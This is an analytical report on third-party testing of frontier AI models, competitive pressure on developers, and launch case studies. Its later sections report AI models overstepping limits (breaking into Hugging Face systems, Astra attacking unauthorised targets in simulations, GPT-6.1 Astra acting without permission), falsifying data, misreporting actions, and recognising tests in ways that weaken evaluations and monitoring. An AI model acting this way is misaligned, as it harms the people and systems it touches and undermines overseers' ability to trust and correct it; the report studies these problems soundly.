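A payment from a developer does not prove that a result is biased, but the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat gives readers good reason to ask whether the payment depends on the findings. System cards rarely include enough of the contract for readers to tell. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an uneven balance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and possible conflicts of interest.

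Philanthropic funding makes an evaluator less dependent on developers but more dependent on the funder. If one large donor left the field, several evaluators might have to cut staff at once, which would affect every developer that uses them. Donors may also prefer certain subjects, which could help explain why evaluators test more for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms to users. The mapping does not test this explanation.

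Competing developers use some of the same evaluators, so companies that launch in the same month may each get less of a shared team's time. An outsider who saw only the system cards would find it hard to tell whether a developer chose to limit testing or couldn't get more of the evaluators' time.

### Public responses to adverse findings

Even a long, deep and independent test may not change what a company does. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues looked for evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. Their study therefore addresses influence rather than access or disclosure.

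Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them. They classed 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks.

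They identified 179 findings that met their preset criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding.

That definition has the advantage that other researchers can check it. But it leaves out several ways in which a company might have responded:

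- It may have fixed the problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator.
- Its contract with the evaluator may have kept the details confidential.
- It may have kept quiet about a safeguard because a description would help attackers to get around it.
- It may have investigated and concluded that the finding was wrong or did not apply to the released model.

The last of these can be reasonable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. A company that disputes a finding could still explain why in public, but this would not count as a mitigation under the study's definition.

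The selection of reports probably makes companies look less responsive than they are. When an evaluator finds a flaw before launch and the developer fixes it, as has happened with UK AISI and CAISI, the finding may go unpublished, so the 449 reports could omit some of these cases. An academic who finds a flaw in a product already on sale is likely to publish it whatever the company does. The study also covers testing after launch, so the 86% is not a failure rate for pre-launch testing.

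Even so, hidden responses would have to be common to reverse the result. To have acted on more than half of the 179 significant findings, companies would need to have responded to at least 65 (42%) of the 154 that have no qualifying public record of a response. If they had responded to a quarter of the 154, about 65% of the significant findings would still have had no response. The public cannot check how many hidden responses there were.

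A study of public responses can show that a company changed its safeguards, as OpenAI did after UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, but not whether the change worked.

Governments rarely made up for missing company responses. Casper and colleagues found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action. They contrast AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the remedies.

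*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that each evaluation end with a structured public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material. If the oversight body also recorded each remedy, researchers could count the remedies made privately without learning the company's secrets.

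### Two other sets of ratings

Ratings of safety frameworks and voluntary commitments offer a check on the rankings above. Researchers who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. They adapted their criteria from industries with decades of experience managing risk, such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were to be expected. As in the Safety Index, Anthropic ranked first, but even its framework was rated far from adequate.

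Another team scored how well companies had documented their progress on eight voluntary commitments to the US government. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. In the Transparency Index, however, OpenAI came second to last among the six companies scored in all three years. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because a company can publish a great deal about its safety measures, which the commitments covered, and almost nothing about its training data, which accounts for many of the Transparency Index's points.

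Results on the same subject can also change when researchers ask companies for information. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed the commitments had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the researchers' requests had led companies to release new information. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

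### Company choice and competitive pressure

None of these studies measures competition. They record what companies disclosed, but not how close a rival was to launching or whether that changed managers' plans. Any conclusion about competition has to come from differences between companies or years.

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on the priority each company gives it, because companies in the same industry made very different choices at the same time. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The researchers also recognize shared pressures, suggesting that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing training data and that companies may hide details of their computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage.

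IBM is a weak example for frontier developers, because it does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to release the most capable model. A narrower comparison covers five companies that do compete at or near the frontier:

| Developer | Risk indicators met, Transparency Index 2025 | Names its contracted risk evaluators | Risk assessment grade, Safety Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | Yes | C+ |
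| OpenAI | 60% | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | No | C+ |
| Meta | 20% | No | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | No | D- |

The differences are smaller than those between IBM and Midjourney but still substantial. Competition does not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from naming their evaluators, so it cannot by itself explain why Google, Meta and xAI do not. Naming an evaluator takes little time and reveals few secrets. Google received a high grade in the Safety Index despite its low score for transparency, which suggests that some companies do more testing than they disclose.

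Competition could still have a substantial effect on openness even though companies differ widely. If it made every developer less open by the same amount, the average would fall but the gaps between them would stay the same. Competition could also create some of the gaps. In the Armstrong model, a developer with a comfortable lead can take more precautions than one with a rival close behind. A company trying to catch up may have fewer staff to spare for writing reports. One company that Wan and colleagues approached declined to take part because its team was too busy, which could reflect competitive pressure or just a small team.

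The overall scores of the five Frontier Model Forum members in the Transparency Index were closer together, from Meta's 31 to Anthropic's 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If so, competition over reputation keeps companies from being very secretive but does little to make them more open than that. This would be a modest version of the "race to the top", though five scores are too little evidence that the companies were watching each other.

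The changes over time are also inconclusive. Average transparency rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but changes in the method could explain much of both movements. Individual companies also moved in different directions. Meta lost 29 points in the 2025 Transparency Index, then rose from sixth to fourth place in the Safety Index between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. A more direct sign of rivalry is the Safety Index reviewers' report that several leading companies weakened their pledges to pause development, some by making them depend on what competitors do.

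Google's Gemini 2.5 is the closest example in these studies of a model launched before its documentation was published. Google published the model card and technical report late, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. A rush to match competitors could have caused the delay, but so could slow internal review, and the publication dates fit both explanations.

Researchers could use the 75 system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* for a better test. They could add the launch dates of each model and its closest competitors, then check whether a developer cites fewer outside evaluations when a rival launches within the same few weeks. Comparing each developer only with itself would control for lasting differences in company culture. They would also need to know how busy the evaluators were.

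## What insiders, experts and company policies say

Launch dates and system cards seldom show why a company gave outsiders so little time. Staff and testers who worked to the deadline may know, and companies sometimes give the reason in their written policies. These accounts and policies are the best public evidence of a company's motives, although many of the people who speak about those motives have something to gain or lose.

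### Early reports from Google and Microsoft

Critics began making this complaint in its present form soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, the New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Microsoft employees had raised similar objections to the technology behind their company's chatbot, but both companies went ahead with their launches. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Google had given ethics a lower priority as it hurried to catch up, citing internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers.

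The timing suggests that a rival's launch brought Google's date forward. But the reviewers whom managers overruled were internal, so neither article shows that outside testers lost time or access. Somebody also objects to most product launches at large companies, so it would help to know how often managers had listened to the same reviewers before ChatGPT appeared.

### Testing time at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months in the past. The reporter, Cristina Criddle, cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, and *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some testers of o3, which OpenAI hoped to launch the following week, had less than one week. People familiar with the matter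 blamed "competitive pressures", and Criddle named Google, Meta and xAI among the competitors.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* match this account, but both summarize Criddle's article, so they add no independent evidence. Another summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), also mentions competition from DeepSeek, which Criddle's article does not.

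OpenAI did not deny that testing took less time, but attributed this to automated tests and other efficiencies. It said that it tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The testers disagreed about the cause and about whether anything had been lost, and their complaints suggest that efficiency is not the whole explanation.

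The launch records partly support the article. METR had two to three weeks with o3, so "just days" was true of some testers but not all. Seven months before the article appeared, METR had only a week with o1-preview. The six months for GPT-4 may be the length of the whole testing campaign rather than any one tester's access.

One former GPT-4 tester told Criddle that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is rare evidence for the last step in the critics' argument, that weaker testing leads to missed harm. A two-week testing window before launch would be too short for such a discovery. But the tester was anonymous, and Criddle does not name the capabilities. Specialist teams with prepared tests might also find the same problems sooner today than individual experts did in 2022.

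The article's complaint about custom models is easier to check. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models given extra training on, for example, virology data. According to Criddle, it had done so only to a limited extent and with an older, less capable model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave results from this kind of test only for GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who spoke under his own name, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its promise. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that its reports were open about its methods. People familiar with the tests said they required outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power, so cost may have mattered as much as time pressure.

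The article is good evidence that testing time fell, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause. An outside tester knows how many days passed between getting the model and the deadline, but may only be guessing at what managers discussed. One person testing o3 attributed the hurry to higher demand. A company with no rivals would also like to meet demand early, though it could wait without losing customers. The eight anonymous sources were also self-selected, since people satisfied with the testing had less reason to call a reporter. On the other hand, current staff who spoke risked their jobs, and OpenAI confirmed that tests had become shorter.

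### The rival clause in OpenAI's policy

Four days after the article, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the framework, a model with "High" ability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development.

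A short section on "marginal risk" deals with rivals. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area, on these conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
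- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the full framework also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it.

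One argument for this clause, unrelated to profit, is that a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm if anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unprotected model. But a company would only lower a safeguard if keeping it had drawbacks. Safeguards take time to build and sometimes block legitimate requests, so a company with competitors may lose customers by using them.

The conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't rule it out. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If the rival then dropped to 20%, OpenAI could go lower again. How far OpenAI could go would depend on the least careful developer, which may have made no promises at all. The condition on overall risk might prevent such large steps, but OpenAI itself judges whether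 that condition is met.

OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary launch decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from high-risk models that other companies have already launched. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when this factor affects the result.

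The clause is stronger evidence of motive than an anonymous complaint, because OpenAI published it even though it makes the company look less careful. It shows that OpenAI expected careless rivals to put pressure on its safeguards and wanted to be able to respond. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause, and the clause itself is not evidence that the company has made one.

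The clause also doesn't concern outside testing, which OpenAI could already skip without mentioning a competitor. Under the framework, OpenAI works with third-party evaluators if it decides a launch warrants deeper tests, and only "when available and feasible". The framework also gives further training as an example of a suitable test for a model whose weights OpenAI will release. That seems narrower than the promise Adler had in mind.

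Some changes in the same revision had no stated connection with rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would deal with it. Critics can dispute that reason, but a looser policy is not in itself evidence of competitive pressure.

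The 2025 version still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for complying with new laws and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. No new version seems to have appeared by the end of November, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clause about rivals will be kept.

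### Pledges to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

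This condition closely resembles the Armstrong model, in which a leading developer takes as many precautions as its lead allows. Because the condition is awkward for Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company in the industry, it is credible evidence of what the company believes about competition. The argument could be sincere and still be convenient, since a developer that is level with its rivals can always say that a pause would achieve nothing. No developer will pause if they all use this argument.

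The Safety Index reviewers criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, for weakening their pause pledges, and called the changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Competitive pressure would explain why four rivals loosened the same kind of promise, but they might also have copied one another or found that their thresholds were harder to measure than they had expected. The campaigners on the panel may have judged the changes harshly, but anyone can compare the old and new policies.

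In its 2025 framework, OpenAI still pledges to stop further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it found that Astra might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It let some Astra work continue under new security rules. Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on whether those rules count as the safeguards the framework requires. The company attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its own research, and did not mention competitors.

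OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes a much more generous promise about rivals. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). This is compatible with OpenAI's policy on lowering safeguards, which would apply when a rival is careless, but OpenAI would decide which kind of rival it faced. In the Charter, OpenAI also expressed concern about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead, 2025), so it recognised the danger before most of today's competitors existed.

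### Executives on the pace of the race

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees who call for a slower pace have less to gain from blaming competitors than their chief executives do, because a slowdown could reduce the value of the employees' own shares. But signers of such letters are self-selected, and many have no part in launch decisions.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His main reasons are the growing use of AI to build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in, which he thinks a more capable group of AI agents could have turned into a catastrophe. He adds that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" and make the risks worse. His warning is about the industry,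 so it is weaker evidence than an admission that Anthropic cut a particular test.

Amodei proposes that Anthropic admit embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do. OpenAI has since begun to admit them too, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress by agreement, partly because coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some of that advantage.

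Amodei also has an interest in this conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on every developer's speed would help Anthropic keep its lead. An executive who blames rivals also makes his own company's compromises look unavoidable. Amodei may still be right, but his word alone is not enough to establish how strong the competitive pressure is.

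Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls the race to the bottom "very real" but describes a pressure in the other direction. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would be a "race to the top" to attract skilled staff, who can see more of a company's practices than most customers can.

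Outsiders have only Amodei's account of this effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds it plausible and usually helpful, but worries that job candidates may mention safety to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how important safety is. He also objects that Anthropic's racing makes others race. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company can pull others upwards more forcefully but also "accelerates the field".

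Amodei's most persuasive evidence is that Anthropic, to its own disadvantage, postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to safety and security. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay.

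Freedom Bunker also reports Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Managers rarely say how close the competition is. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. Twenty working days of outside testing would use up almost a third if all other launch preparations had to wait, and much less if they could continue during testing.

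With a lead that short, the Armstrong model would predict few precautions, yet Anthropic says it added some. Perhaps customers, staff and governments reward caution more than the model assumes, or the company expects its rivals to follow. Outsiders also cannot check whether training would have started in November. Similarly, OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. If both accounts are accurate, strong competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down. The accounts are less informative about outside scrutiny, because a company can spend all the extra time on its own security and alignment work.

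Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a different view from Amodei in September. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If companies can make such decisions alone, rivalry is less of an obstacle than Amodei suggests. But Zuckerberg's position also suits Meta, because a joint slowdown would make it harder for the company to catch up.

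### A panel of 272 experts

Experts outside the companies can estimate how dangerous competition is, although they cannot observe managers' motives. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

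The experts first assumed that companies and governments would continue their existing practices without further measures against AI risks. On that assumption, they gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49, level with dangerous capabilities at the top of the list. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

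The 16.6% average has a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. This interval describes uncertainty about the average, not how widely the experts' opinions varied. An average of about 16.6% could come from a panel that broadly agreed, or from one where half the experts said 3% and the other half said 30%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions of harm could shift them.

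The question's wording makes the result a weaker test of the critics' claim. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or "state-like actors" that increases the risk of unsafe releases. The definition therefore includes the claim critics need to prove, that racing makes developers less careful. It also groups companies with states and does not separate outside testing from other precautions.

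The panel is not independent of the research on racing either. Many panellists also co-wrote the paper, whose authors include The Anh Han, who helped build the race models and run the racing experiment, and Stephen Casper, who studied companies' responses to adverse findings. The panel's views may be well informed, but they do not independently confirm the race models.

When the experts assumed that practical measures were taken against each risk, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10%, while those for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and three other risks stayed above 10%. The panel evidently thought careless racing was a serious danger that companies and governments could do a good deal to reduce.

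## Six models launched, restricted or withheld

The experts' estimates cover the whole industry. Individual launches show what a company did when a rival was close, what it had promised, and what outsiders were able to examine before launch. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra all reached the public, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

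### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, the month after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI released GPT-4.5. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini followed in April. Quick outside tests were not unusual that spring. For example, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, according to miclchen.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading developers signed voluntary commitments on their most capable models. They agreed to be open about how they assess risks and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play. Outside groups later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than three weeks, but Google did not name them.

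Google published no model card at launch. It called the March version experimental and said a card would come with the full release. A short card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the public began using the model, and a longer technical report came later. In August, 60 British members of parliament and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

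The case fits the critics' claim on disclosure but not on testing time, since three weeks is longer than most of the testing periods on record. Nothing public shows that a competitor's launch determined Google's date, but Google chose to launch before the model card was ready when it could have waited. The "experimental" label, which any developer could use, made that choice easier because it let Google offer the model to the public while treating the documentation as not yet due.

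Google has since become quicker to publish safety documents. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a report on tests for dangerous abilities the same day. It still discloses less than OpenAI or Anthropic about who its outside testers are.

### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, about four weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, which the industry was expecting. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments. In February it had published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, a deadline it missed.

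xAI published no system card with Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders could not see the results. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for this. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card and its revised framework.

In its survey answer, xAI reported more than five weeks of outside testing. If that is accurate, a lack of time before launch does not explain the company's silence, because writing up finished tests takes much less time than running them. xAI may have given disclosure a low priority or disliked the results. If the answer is wrong, Grok 4 fits the critique better than any other model here.

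The criticism from OpenAI and Anthropic staff is an example of competition encouraging openness. As employees of rival companies, they understood what was missing and had a reason to point it out. They also had an interest in making xAI look careless, but their complaint was easy to check. It may have led xAI to publish the card sooner, though xAI did not say so.

xAI also went ahead with the launch a day after removing antisemitic posts that an earlier version of Grok had made on the social network X.

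In November 2025, xAI published a model card alongside Grok 4.1, which was an improvement in timing. The company did not become more open in general, though, since it declined to answer the 2026 Safety Index survey.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, each with a published system card. At the time, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic still had its pledge to pause, which it dropped 19 days later.

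UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, and CAISI had a week. Apollo Research received its second checkpoint on Monday 26 January, so it had at most eight working days with that version. According to Anthropic's card, Apollo's early tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore expected to learn little without substantial new experiments. It gave no formal assessment because, as Anthropic says in the passage miclchen quotes, developing those experiments "would have taken a significant amount of time".

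If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. If Apollo had published a reassuring result after a few days, readers might have given it more weight than it deserved. By declining, Apollo protected the value of its other assessments.

Apollo's decision only partly supports the critics. More time would have let Apollo attempt the new experiments, and the launch went ahead without them. But the underlying problem was with the method, and nobody knows whether four weeks would have been enough to solve it. The decision had no visible effect on the launch date. Where outside testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model even if an evaluator refuses to vouch for it.

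Anthropic disclosed all this itself, including how little time UK AISI had. A less open company could have left Apollo out of the card, and few readers would have known that an assessment was missing.

The list by miclchen has no entry for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is unclear whether outside evaluators had one day or several weeks to test it. OpenAI's rival launch therefore cannot serve as a control for Anthropic's.

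The shared launch date of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has several possible explanations, although it looks like the clearest sign of rivalry in these histories. Anthropic might have moved its launch forward to match OpenAI's, which would have cut the time for testing. One company might instead have had a finished model and waited for the other, which would have allowed more testing. The dates could also have coincided by chance. To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what date each company was planning a month before the launch.

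### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Astra was not involved. An article in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, attributes the main role to an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

OpenAI nevertheless delayed Astra to improve its security and monitoring. It paused some training for two weeks and stopped any work on Astra that did not comply with its new safeguards. It also required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, and restricted their use at first. OpenAI had promised some measures of this kind in its Preparedness Framework before the break-in.

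OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and a day after Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's previous major release, GPT-5.6, had come out a little under two months earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be the company's last major model for a while, but OpenAI was already planning GPT-6.1 for October. The company had slowed down compared with its own plans but was still releasing major models about two months apart.

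OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first, and to paying subscribers over the following days. The restriction on cyber features was more substantial. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of tasks that required working code to demonstrate a security flaw, while the same model completed 92% with the permissions OpenAI gives to vetted security professionals. Most customers therefore bought a product that refused work it could do, which is a commercial sacrifice for OpenAI.

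Several outside groups examined Astra before launch, and OpenAI summarises their work in the system card:

| Evaluator | Time and access | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | "Limited" time; could read the model's reasoning | Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 simulations |
| Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with fast access to a near-final version and its reasoning | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
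| SecureBio | Versions with and without safeguards; time not stated | The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Irregular | Time not stated | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke into no fully hardened target |
| Four private red teams | Could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request; time not stated | No jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |

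The red teams could see the safeguards, which goes beyond the black-box access that most evaluators had at earlier launches. But outside testing seems to have taken up little of the delay. Apollo had three days, and UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well a monitor would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. A company that postpones a launch by weeks does not necessarily give evaluators a near-final version any sooner.

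The short testing window and Astra's awareness of tests together limited what Apollo could conclude. At the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Apollo's samples included a statement that Astra was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had reasoned similarly about Opus 4.6, but this time it allowed the numbers to be published with that warning. Apollo also had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of GPT-5.5, because it had no access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is at least one exception to OpenAI's account that it has given Apollo such access since GPT-5.

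### What UK AISI found and when

The most instructive comparison is between OpenAI's own test of whether Astra stays within its task and UK AISI's test of the same tendency.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model extremely difficult hacking problems and plants an easier, forbidden target nearby. In its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. (The system card gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.)

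UK AISI tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

These results are compatible because the tests differ. OpenAI's test had only two planted targets, while UK AISI's offered a whole simulated internet. A company designing a test after an accident will naturally test for something like that accident. A model can pass that test and still do something similar in a different setting, which is a practical reason to want a second examiner.

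Astra often suspected that UK AISI's test environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it had worked out that they were fake, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real situations. UK AISI was still investigating this. It also noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds, so a model's stated belief about whether its environment is real is not a reliable safeguard.

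OpenAI put the main UK AISI findings in the system card on launch day. On 9 September, after customers had started using Astra, it expanded the card's warnings about its alignment tests, adding that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings. An outside critique, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that OpenAI's evidence did not fully support several of its claims, including its view that some results showing better behaviour were good news about the model's alignment.

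On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute published its own account, which found that Astra carried out these unauthorised simulated attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. The institute's findings in the system card don't include this comparison. OpenAI's headline claim at launch was that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. Both can be true, because OpenAI based its claim on a wider set of tests, but readers didn't learn until 25 days later that an independent body had found the opposite on this measure.

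OpenAI knew the main findings of UK AISI's tests when it released Astra. It launched the model with extra monitoring, which can pause a conversation when it detects serious misbehaviour. OpenAI based that system on one it already used internally, and did not present it as a response to UK AISI.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had decided against it, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

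OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its actions to users. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify.

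The fault was partly a side effect of making GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to give up before finishing a task, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain described how hard it is to train an agent to persist through obstacles without exceeding its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

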